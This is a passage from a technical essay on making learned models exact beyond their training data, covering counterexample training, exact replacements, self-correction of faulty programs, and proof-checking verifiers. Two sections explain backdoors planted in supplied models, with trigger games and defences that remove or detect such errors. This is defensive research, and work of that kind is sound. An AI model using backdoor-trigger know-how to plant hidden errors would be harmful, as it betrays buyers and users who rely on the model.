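In another version of the proof, the choice of inputs carries the information instead of the labels. Each bit of a helpful message determines whether one input has probability p or 2p, and the learner recovers the message by counting how often each input appears. Someone who knows f can tell the learner a lot just by choosing examples. *Learning through Internalization* (2026), which calls a helpful mismatch "positive distribution shift", includes a variant in which the training distribution may depend on the target.

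Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the example with changed inputs works because a few training examples are far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural cases exist. Sums with long carries are similarly rare and informative, but an efficient learner that looked for rules about digits could find those rules in ordinary sums.

### Training on counterexamples

A developer who doesn't know which inputs would help can use the model's errors to choose them. The developer fits h to the data, searches for an input x where h(x) ≠ f(x), adds x with its correct output to the training data, and fits again, stopping when the search finds no such input. Each round is one of Angluin's equivalence queries, except that the answer comes from a search that can miss errors.

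The number of rounds depends on which errors the search returns. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) explains this with functions that output 1 on exactly one string. A wrong proposal differs from f on two strings, the one the learner guessed and the one where f is 1. If an adversary keeps returning the learner's own guess, a learner restricted to such functions may need 1,048,575 proposals for 20 bits. The learner needs only about two counterexamples on average if a coin flip decides which of the two strings comes back.

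Parities don't have this weakness. If the learner's parity fits all earlier examples, it is also correct on every sum of those inputs modulo 2. A counterexample therefore can't be one of these sums, so it halves the number of remaining candidates. For 20 bits, the learner needs at most 20 counterexamples, whichever ones the adversary chooses.

Braverman and colleagues prove a bound for counterexamples chosen by a rule that stays the same if the learner's hypothesis h and the target f are swapped. This covers random counterexamples and the first disagreement in a fixed list. For a finite class, the expected number of queries is at most of order d, the Littlestone dimension of the class. This is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner by choosing inputs one at a time, when the learner must predict each output before seeing it. It is 1 for the single-string functions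 and 20 for parities on 20 bits. The theorem doesn't cover gradient search, because gradient search uses the slopes of h but not those of f.

Random counterexamples can also fail when the class is infinite. Suppose f outputs 1 on a single whole number, and each number n is drawn with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the learner guesses that this number is 1 when it is 30, a random counterexample has about a one in 537 million chance of revealing the answer. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) states that no bound on the expected number of queries holds for all targets in such cases. A bound of roughly d holds again if the target is also drawn at random.

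When users only report that an answer is wrong, without giving the right one, Braverman and colleagues' bound rises to order d·k·log k, where k is the number of possible outputs. A developer who can compute f can supply the right answers and avoid this increase.

### How many counterexamples are enough

Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness*, assume that each counterexample is a fresh draw from D restricted to the error region. For a class of VC dimension d, their algorithm then reaches an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of queries of order

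(d + log(1/δ)) · log⁹(1/ε).

PAC learning can require on the order of d/ε random examples, where d is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class and ε is the allowed error rate. If a model is wrong on one input in a million, finding a mistake takes about a million random examples on average, whereas every counterexample reveals one.

Suppose h has an error of η, and the learner fits a second function to on the order of d counterexamples. The second function is probably correct on at least half of the region where h is wrong. If the learner could use the second function in that region and h elsewhere, the error would be at most η/2, and 20 such rounds would bring it below one in a million. But the learner doesn't know where h is wrong, so the algorithm takes a vote among all the functions it has fitted.

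Each new function also has to remain correct where the vote is already right, but counterexamples come only from places where the vote is wrong. Głuch and Urbanke solve this by flipping the vote's output wherever it has a particular margin and submitting the altered function. Points in that region that were correct are now errors, so the query can return them as counterexamples. The algorithm also caps the size of the vote, because otherwise the vote could become so firmly wrong in some regions that later functions could not correct it. In practice, developers can simply keep ordinary examples in the training data, since an adding network retrained only on long carries might start carrying where it shouldn't.

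The ninth power makes the bound weak at realistic error rates. Ignoring constants, log⁹(1/ε) falls below 1/ε only when ε is less than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The bound also doesn't count the work of finding counterexamples. If the error rate is one in a million, a tester who samples from D needs a million draws on average to find one. A gradient search may be much faster, but the errors it returns need not be typical of the error region. Głuch and Urbanke mention this difference when they relate their theorem to image experiments from 2019. In those experiments, training on adversarial images that stayed close to the real data lowered the ordinary error rate.

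The number of rounds a neural network needs depends on how many other errors each correction fixes. The adding machine, which gets 4,500 pairs wrong, would need 4,500 rounds if each refit fixed only the pair that the search returned, but only one if refitting on the first counterexample corrected how it handles carries. The nine rounds of retraining in Go were closer to the first case.

### Replacing the fitted part

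A developer can also replace the learned approximation with an exact calculation. Rocha and colleagues argue that nothing else works outside the training distribution. By their criterion, a system generalises to such an input only if the representation it uses there is "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data. The parts and operations of one must correspond to those of the other, so that they agree on every permitted input. For a circuit C that adds binary numbers, this means that

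value(C(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b)

for all strings a and b, where value(a) is the number that a represents. Floating-point code for x² also qualifies, apart from rounding. A chain of straight pieces fitted to x² does not, however small its error on the training data.

A program that computes an exact probability meets the criterion, but rounding a network's output to 0 or 1 doesn't guarantee that the network does. Any method can be used to find the right structure. In 2018, Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette used gradient descent to search for logical rules, then ran the rules without the network. A program learned from the integers 0 to 6 worked on test integers of any size.

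For systems that combine exact and learned parts, Rocha and colleagues propose that a quantity inherits the limits of all the learned components used to compute it, and only those. When a language model calls a calculator to multiply, the answer is exact for the numbers the calculator receives, but the model supplies those numbers. If the model copies 357 as 375, the calculator will multiply the wrong number.

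Building in a symmetry similarly helps only with the changes in input that the symmetry covers. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on the target 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. Some networks received r from an exact formula and had to learn only how the target depends on r. Their error stayed at about 0.05 at unseen angles, because changing the angle does not change r. At unseen distances, their error was 4.88, worse than the 2.42 of ordinary networks.

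Errors can also grow from one fitted stage to the next, though a stage computed exactly adds no error of its own. If each fitted stage adds an error of 0.0001 and doubles the error it receives, the total can reach 105 after 20 stages. If each stage halves the error it receives, the total never exceeds 0.0002.

When f already has a fast program, calling that program is usually the simplest fix. A network makes more sense when the exact version is too slow or too large, as with the collision-avoidance table, or when nobody has the program yet.

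### Which distant queries can be settled

Rocha and colleagues also argue that a model needs the right structure to determine when to decline to answer. Their target function was sin(x² + y²). The 1,200 training points lay within a quarter-circle, at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, and the test points lay at distances from 2.2 to 4. A search through formulas built from a fixed set of operators recovered the target, with a mean squared error of 8.8 × 10⁻³³ on the training data.

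The sine repeats whenever r² = x² + y² grows by 2π. The training data cover r² from 1 to 4.84, so they determine the sine's value at a distant point if subtracting a whole number of periods brings that point's r² into this range.

| Distance r | r² | r² after subtracting whole periods | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | no |
| 3.0 | 9.00 | 2.72 | yes |
| 3.5 | 12.25 | 5.97 | no |
| 3.8 | 14.44 | 1.87 | yes |

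This settles 56.3% of the test points, and the formula's error on them was about 10⁻¹⁶. An ensemble of six networks had an error of 4.43 on the same points, although the target always lies between −1 and 1. The disagreement among the networks was only about a quarter of their error, so it understated how wrong they were. A detector based on distance from the training data rejected both the settled and the unsettled queries. The settled points were on average farther from the data than the unsettled ones, and the networks disagreed more about them, so both warning signals wrongly ranked the settled group as the riskier one.

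The experiment is good evidence against using distance to test whether a query has a known answer. However, the 56.3% figure applies only to a learner that knows the function repeats every 2π in r² and nothing else about its shape. The recovered formula also gives the right answer to the other 43.7% of queries. Someone who doubts the formula there has little reason to trust the period either, because the training data cover only 0.61 of one period and never show the function repeating. The periodicity came from the formula, which could be recovered because people had included sine among the operators.

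When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine, the search returned a wrong formula. That formula still beat the next-best one by more than their threshold, so the error could not be detected from the margin. Because the data had no noise, the training error of 0.022 showed that the formula was wrong. With noisy data, a wrong formula can be much harder to detect, as the earlier comparison of the sine with its Taylor polynomial showed.

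### A definition or an empirical claim

For a mathematical function, the criterion is close to a definition. Long multiplication and repeated addition use different steps but give the same product, so we cannot require a model that multiplies to copy one particular process. If structural equivalence then means only that the outputs agree on every input, the criterion reduces to the statement that a model is correct everywhere if it computes f everywhere.

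The criterion is false if generalising only means making smaller errors. Dakhmouche and Gorji reduced the network's error on the sine function outside the training range without making the network exact. Their change also lowered the mean squared error on electricity data, from 15.0 to 11.5 in the shortest forecasts but only from 12.2 to 12.0 in the longest. A forecast of electricity demand may be useful despite a moderate error, but the answer to a multiplication is wrong even if it is only off by one.

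The rule for mixed systems has more empirical content, because anyone can apply it to an architecture before testing it. It correctly predicted that the networks with exact distances would cope with new angles but not with new distances. Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem, and they list results that would count against it:

- a fully differentiable system that uses a fitted approximation yet matches a target exactly under adversarially chosen shifts, where the target isn't made of straight pieces
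- exactness that builds up across subject areas without people specifying the structure for each one
- steady improvement outside the training distribution from more data or parameters alone, on a target the architecture cannot represent exactly.

The first test is hard to apply. Rocha and colleagues count a ReLU network's success on |x| as support for their view, because such a network can represent |x| exactly. A defender of this view could explain any other success the same way after the fact. A fair test would require establishing beforehand which functions the architecture can represent, which is straightforward for a small ReLU network but much less so for a transformer that writes out its steps.

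### Networks that learn exact steps

The most direct challenge to the criterion is a proof that trained networks can do exact arithmetic. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A large enough ensemble of them learns binary addition and multiplication exactly, with high probability. It can also learn "subtract and branch if negative", an instruction that is enough on its own to build any computer program.

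Each training example is a single rule, not a complete sum. It sets a small block of the input to a particular pattern, leaves the other blocks at zero, and gives that pattern's effect on the next state. For example, if both bits in a column are 1, the network should write 0 and carry 1. The procedure rounds the network's output and feeds it back as the next input until the calculation finishes. For ten-bit numbers, 40 training examples are enough to cover all 1,048,576 pairs, and addition takes at most 20 steps.

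The rules don't interfere with one another because the encoding represents them as perpendicular vectors. A new input is then a combination of patterns from the training data. The trained network's expected output is enough to determine which bits should be 1. Individual networks' outputs vary randomly around that expectation, but averaging enough of their outputs reduces the variation until rounding removes it.

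This answers the claim that small errors must build up whenever a calculation uses fitted parts. Digital circuits also compute exactly with imprecise voltages, because each stage restores them to one of two levels. Rounding is not differentiable, so Back de Luca and colleagues' system may not count as a refutation under the first test, but that seems a poor reason to dismiss it. The stronger objection is that people divided the algorithm into rules, chose the encoding and supplied the loop. The networks learned what to do at each step of addition, but they did not learn how to break it into steps.

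### Models that write programs

A model can also find the procedure by writing a program. Rocha and colleagues discuss evidence from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles in which a system must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs. In 2024, Wen-Ding Li and colleagues trained models with the same architecture either to write a Python program for each puzzle or to output the answer grid directly. Writing programs worked better for precise calculations and combinations of several ideas, while direct prediction worked better for puzzles about fuzzier visual concepts. Combining the two methods came close to human performance.

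The organisers' technical report on the 2025 competition, published in 2026, identifies repeated refinement as the year's main theme. A system proposes a solution to a puzzle, receives feedback and improves the solution, which in some of the strongest entries is a Python program. Rocha and colleagues regard this as support for their criterion, because the final program runs exactly. But this is equally good evidence for the opposing view that learned systems can find exact procedures themselves. The approach also nearly meets the second test, since nobody specifies a new structure for each puzzle, although people did supply Python and its exact arithmetic.

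Searching for programs is also difficult. With 10 symbols, there are a trillion programs of length 12. If the task splits into three stages that the search can solve separately with programs of length 4, there are only 30,000 candidates, but a person or an algorithm has to find the right split. Rocha and colleagues also cite comparisons in which methods that search for formulas failed to recover a substantial share of known equations.

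They accept that whoever chooses the operators influences the answer, but reply that a network has built-in biases too, which come from its architecture, starting weights and training procedure. That is fair, and a list of operators is easier to inspect and change. But the designer still has to include the right ones, as the missing sine showed.

A program that fits all the examples may still be wrong. If the examples for multiplication only multiply numbers by themselves, for instance, the formula (a² + b²)/2 fits them all but fails whenever a and b differ. A developer who can compute f can test the program on other inputs and discard it if it gives wrong answers. A person can also read a short program and, in simple cases, prove that it equals f on every input, which is far harder to do for a large network.

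## Turning average accuracy into accuracy on every input

For some functions f, a short program can use a network that is sometimes wrong to produce answers that are almost certainly right on every input, even those the network gets wrong. The program runs the network on random inputs and combines the outputs using an equation that f satisfies. The developer has to know this equation but doesn't have to be able to compute f.

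### Correcting a linear function

Let p be a prime and let f(x) = ax mod p, where a is a fixed number that the developer may not know. Suppose that a program P is wrong on 10% of the p possible inputs. To find f(x), a corrector draws u at random from 0 to p − 1 and calculates

P(x + u) − P(u),

with all arithmetic modulo p. If both calls return the right output, the result is a(x + u) − au = ax, which is f(x). The number u is uniformly random, and so is x + u, because adding x only shifts the p possible values around. Each call is therefore wrong with probability 10%. The two calls depend on each other, but the chance that at least one of them is wrong is still at most 10% + 10%. Each trial is right with probability at least 80%.

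The corrector runs 50 trials with a fresh u each time and returns the majority result. It can fail only if at least 25 trials are wrong. In the worst case, each trial is wrong with probability 0.2, so a particular pattern with k wrong trials has probability 0.2^k × 0.8^(50−k). For k of 25 or more, this is at most 0.2^25 × 0.8^25. There are at most 2^50 patterns, so the probability of failure is at most

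2^50 × 0.2^25 × 0.8^25 = 0.64^25 ≈ 0.000014.

The proof uses only the number of errors, so it holds even if an adversary chooses both x and where the errors are, provided that P doesn't change after the corrector draws u. The corrector runs P on random inputs because, if P is wrong at x, running it on x 50 times would give 50 wrong answers.

A function f is random self-reducible if there is a rule that computes f(x) from the values of f at a few random inputs. Each input must be uniformly random on its own, though the inputs may depend on one another. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to work on encryption by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in the 1980s. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld later used it to correct faulty programs.

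Parity is a linear function modulo 2, so the same method works. If a network is wrong on 1% of 20-bit strings, each trial is wrong with probability at most 2%. For every string, the majority vote of 11 trials is then wrong with probability below one in a million.

### Polynomials and multiplication

Now let f be a polynomial of degree d in several variables, again modulo a prime p. The corrector picks a random direction u and looks at the points x + tu on a line through x. Along this line, f is a polynomial of degree at most d in the single variable t, so its values at d + 1 non-zero values of t determine its value at t = 0, which is f(x). For every non-zero t, the point x + tu is uniformly random. Richard Lipton showed in 1989 that this works whenever d is less than p − 1. For degree 2, the rule is

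f(x) = 3f(x + u) − 3f(x + 2u) + f(x + 3u).

For 7 × 8 modulo 101 with the random direction (20, 30), the three calls are 27 × 38, 47 × 68 and 67 × 98, and the correct replies are 16, 65 and 1. The rule gives 48 − 195 + 1 = −146, which equals 56 modulo 101.

A trial now fails with probability up to d + 1 times P's error rate, and the majority vote works only if this is below one half. P may therefore be wrong on almost 17% of inputs when the degree d is 2, but on less than 2.4% when d is 20.

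A related method can repair a network that multiplies ordinary twenty-digit numbers and is right on 99% of random pairs. It relies on the identity

xy = (x + u)(y + v) − u(y + v) − (x + u)v + uv.

If the corrector reduces x + u and y + v modulo 10^20, each of the four products involves a uniformly random pair, and the result gives the last twenty digits of xy. The corrector, which itself only adds and subtracts, then repeats the procedure modulo 10^20 − 1. Subtracting the last twenty digits from this second result, modulo 10^20 − 1, leaves the first twenty digits. For 37 × 48, the same steps with 100 and 99 give 76 and 93, which differ by 17, so the product is 1776. With 21 trials for each modulus, or 168 calls in all, the answer is wrong with probability below one in 100 million for every pair.

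### An example that needs random errors

A corrector that could add exactly would not need a network for addition, so *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a faulty program does all the addition and subtraction modulo n. The example assumes that the program is wrong on 15% of inputs, chosen independently at random. To add x and y, the corrector picks a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results.

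If the first two replies are right, the final call always adds two numbers whose sum is x + y. For n = 1,000, only 1,000 of the million possible pairs have that sum. With randomly placed errors, the program is right on about 850 of them, so the majority vote works. An adversary could instead make the program wrong on all 1,000. The program's error rate on additions would then be only 0.1%, but the corrector would fail on that sum nearly every time. The linear corrector above avoids this problem because each of its calls can fall on any input.

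### Removing planted errors without finding them

The distinction matters when a company supplies a model and may have planted errors in it, known as a backdoor. These errors can be undetectable, so Goldwasser and colleagues try to remove them without detecting them first. They require the cleaned model to be practically the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered. The buyer can test the delivered model's average accuracy but has to make assumptions about the true labels and the distribution of inputs.

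Their global method produces a complete clean model. It assumes that the inputs are uniformly random strings of ±1 bits. As explained earlier, every function of such bits is a weighted sum of products of bits. The method also assumes that the true labels are close to a function whose non-zero weights all have size at least τ. It then takes two steps:

- The Goldreich–Levin algorithm calls the suspect model to find the products with large weights. If the model is accurate enough, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the true one. Products that belong in the sum then have weights of at least 2τ/3 in the model, and all others have at most τ/3, so the list comes out the same wherever the errors are.
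- The buyer estimates the weights themselves from labelled examples that did not come from the supplier.

When the outputs are also ±1, the suspect model's error rate must be at most (τ/12)². For the majority of three bits, where every weight has size 1/2, this is 0.17%. The limit is much stricter for functions of more bits. If the labels depend on about ten of 1,000 bits, τ can be as small as 2/1,000, and the model must be wrong on at most one input in 36 million. Confirming that takes more than 100 million labelled tests. In theory the method is still faster than learning such functions from random examples, a task with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

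The local method corrects one answer at a time. It assumes that the true labels are close to a linear function of n real numbers and that the inputs are uniform over a bounded convex region. To correct the answer at x, the method draws a random point and follows the line from x through that point to the boundary. It then draws a second point on this line, favouring the far end so that the second point is also uniformly random over the region. A straight line through the model's outputs at the two points gives an estimate at x, and the method returns the median of many such estimates. Calls at u and x − u no longer work here, because x − u may lie outside the region or in a part of it that the attacker has corrupted. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of calls doesn't depend on n.

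The method magnifies small errors here, which it does not do in arithmetic modulo a prime. With n = 100 variables, half of all random points lie more than 99.3% of the way from x to the boundary. The two points are therefore usually close together, and a slight error at either one tilts the line through them. To get within δ of the linear function at every x, the method needs a model that is within δ/(20n) on 99% of inputs. For n = 100, the model must be 2,000 times as precise as the result. For polynomials of degree d, errors are magnified by a factor of order (nd²)^d. Ignoring constants, this is 729 million for a cubic in 100 variables.

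Randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial inputs, also combines several calls to the model, but all of them are on inputs near x. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's outputs throughout the neighbourhood of x, which barely changes the model's average accuracy.

### Defending against a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask what a defender can do with only a known class of functions and no labels from the true one. They answer with a game:

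- An attacker chooses a distribution D and a function f from the class.
- Chance draws an input from D, called the trigger.
- The attacker chooses another function f* from the class that differs from f at the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of D.
- The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which it is.

The game would be hopeless for the defender if the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f. Suppose each function outputs 1 on a single string. The attacker could start from the function that outputs 1 on the trigger and replace it with another. Whether or not the attacker had replaced the function, the defender would see a random function of this kind and an unrelated random input.

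With unlimited computing power, the best defender's chance of losing is proportional to dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class, until it reaches one half. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function it received and learns a new function from them. Even if it received f*, the sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input where f* and f differ, so the new function usually predicts what f would output at the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises the alarm if the new functions' vote contradicts the function it received. For d = 20 and ε of one in a million, it loses at most about 0.03% of games.

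If an efficient algorithm can PAC learn a class, a defender can also protect that class efficiently. Christiano and colleagues show that the converse is false by constructing classes that a defender can protect efficiently but no efficient algorithm can learn. They also show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

For decision trees, defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree reads one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose the inputs are uniform, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and f and f* differ on at most one input in 2^40. If the trigger reaches depth j in one tree and depth k in the other, the trees also differ on every input that shares the bits on those two paths. These inputs make up at least 2^−(j+k) of the total, so j + k must be at least 40. But a random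 input has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching depth 20 in f. The trigger is therefore almost always deeper than 20 in f*, and the defender can reject any input that reaches depth 20.

This defence protects only against triggers drawn at random, whereas self-correction also protects an input that the attacker picks. But unlike self-correction, this defence doesn't require an equation for f.

### What the corrector needs to know

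The function f must have some structure. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if f could be any function, querying the suspect model has no real advantage over collecting fresh labelled examples, because the value of f at one input gives no information about its value at another.

The random calls must also follow the distribution on which the model is accurate. Suppose a developer trains and tests a network to compute ax modulo a twenty-digit prime, using only x below 1,000. To correct the network's answer at x = 357, the corrector calls it at x + u, which nearly always has about twenty digits, so high accuracy on short numbers doesn't help. Self-correction can remove rare errors within a distribution, but it cannot extend a model to longer inputs.

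Every answer also takes many calls, 100 in the first example, so the method is mainly useful when f is slow to compute or when nobody knows its coefficients.

Until recently, people had to derive these equations by hand. Erata and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a 2026 conference, built a tool called Bitween that searches for them. It runs a program at related random inputs, such as x, r, x + r and x − r, and uses linear regression to look for an equation among products of the outputs. It then checks the equation formally. Bitween found equations for 43 of 80 scientific and machine-learning functions. When a language model could propose other inputs to try, the number rose to 64. From 15 random samples, Bitween found the first known equation of this kind for the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)):

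σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

Although the equation is exact, it doesn't by itself guarantee correction at every x, because on a bounded interval x + r can fall outside the range where the program is accurate. The same problem led Goldwasser and colleagues to their sampling method.

### Checking each answer

If f has no suitable equation, a model may still be able to prove that individual answers are correct. Amit and colleagues train models to prove their answers to a verifier, a short hand-written program with two guarantees. For every input, some proof makes the verifier accept the correct answer. For every input and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever proof the model gives. Proving a single answer is much easier than verifying a whole network.

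Their example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The greatest common divisor of 357 and 648 is 3, and the proof is the pair −49 and 27, because

−49 × 357 + 27 × 648 = 3.

The verifier checks this equation and that 3 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 357 and 648 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 3 and cannot be larger than 3. No proof can make the verifier accept a wrong answer, so s is zero.

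Amit and colleagues trained transformers with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

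During reinforcement learning, the model generated its own proofs and learned from those the verifier accepted. This took four million training steps. Adding steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training examples was faster and worked better. Models trained this way also proved answers that needed more steps than their training examples showed.

The verifier's guarantee holds for every input, but the model's success rate at writing proofs is only an average. Unlike a self-corrector, which always returns an answer, this method can leave the user without an accepted one. With the best model, this happens on about 4% of pairs, even though more than half of the rejected answers are correct. A rejection works like a refusal to answer, but it requires no assumption about where the inputs come from.

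Amit and colleagues also acknowledge that each function currently needs its own model. In theory, suitable proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, but producing them may take far more computing power than anyone has.

They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a widely used way to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. Checking answers during training doesn't guarantee that later answers will be correct, so the user still has to run the verifier on each one.

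### Verifiers that can be wrong

Language models often give their reasons in ordinary prose, which a short program can't check. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) therefore trains the verifier as well as the prover. A learned verifier is also an approximator, so it has its own error region.

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies how many examples it takes to learn a verifier that accepts no faulty reasoning. If each problem can have any number of correct proofs and the examples show only some of them, the paper's bound grows in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers, whereas the bound for ordinary PAC learning grows only with the logarithm of that number. For a million candidates, that means about a million versus about 14, before the other factors in each bound.

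A good verifier can make a weak model much more useful. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right 10% of the time, so it completes 20 steps correctly with probability 10^−20. If a perfect verifier checks every step and the model has up to 50 independent attempts at each, the probability rises to 90%. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves an exponential improvement with a verifier that learns as it goes. Its guarantees hold even if a single wrong verdict from the verifier makes the model useless.

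Human verifiers also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most research either uses verification to train models or assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. The paper instead studies a fallible person reviewing a fixed model's answers. Soundness then depends on the reviewer as well as the proof system, and a reviewer who overlooks the same mistakes as the model will accept its wrong answers.
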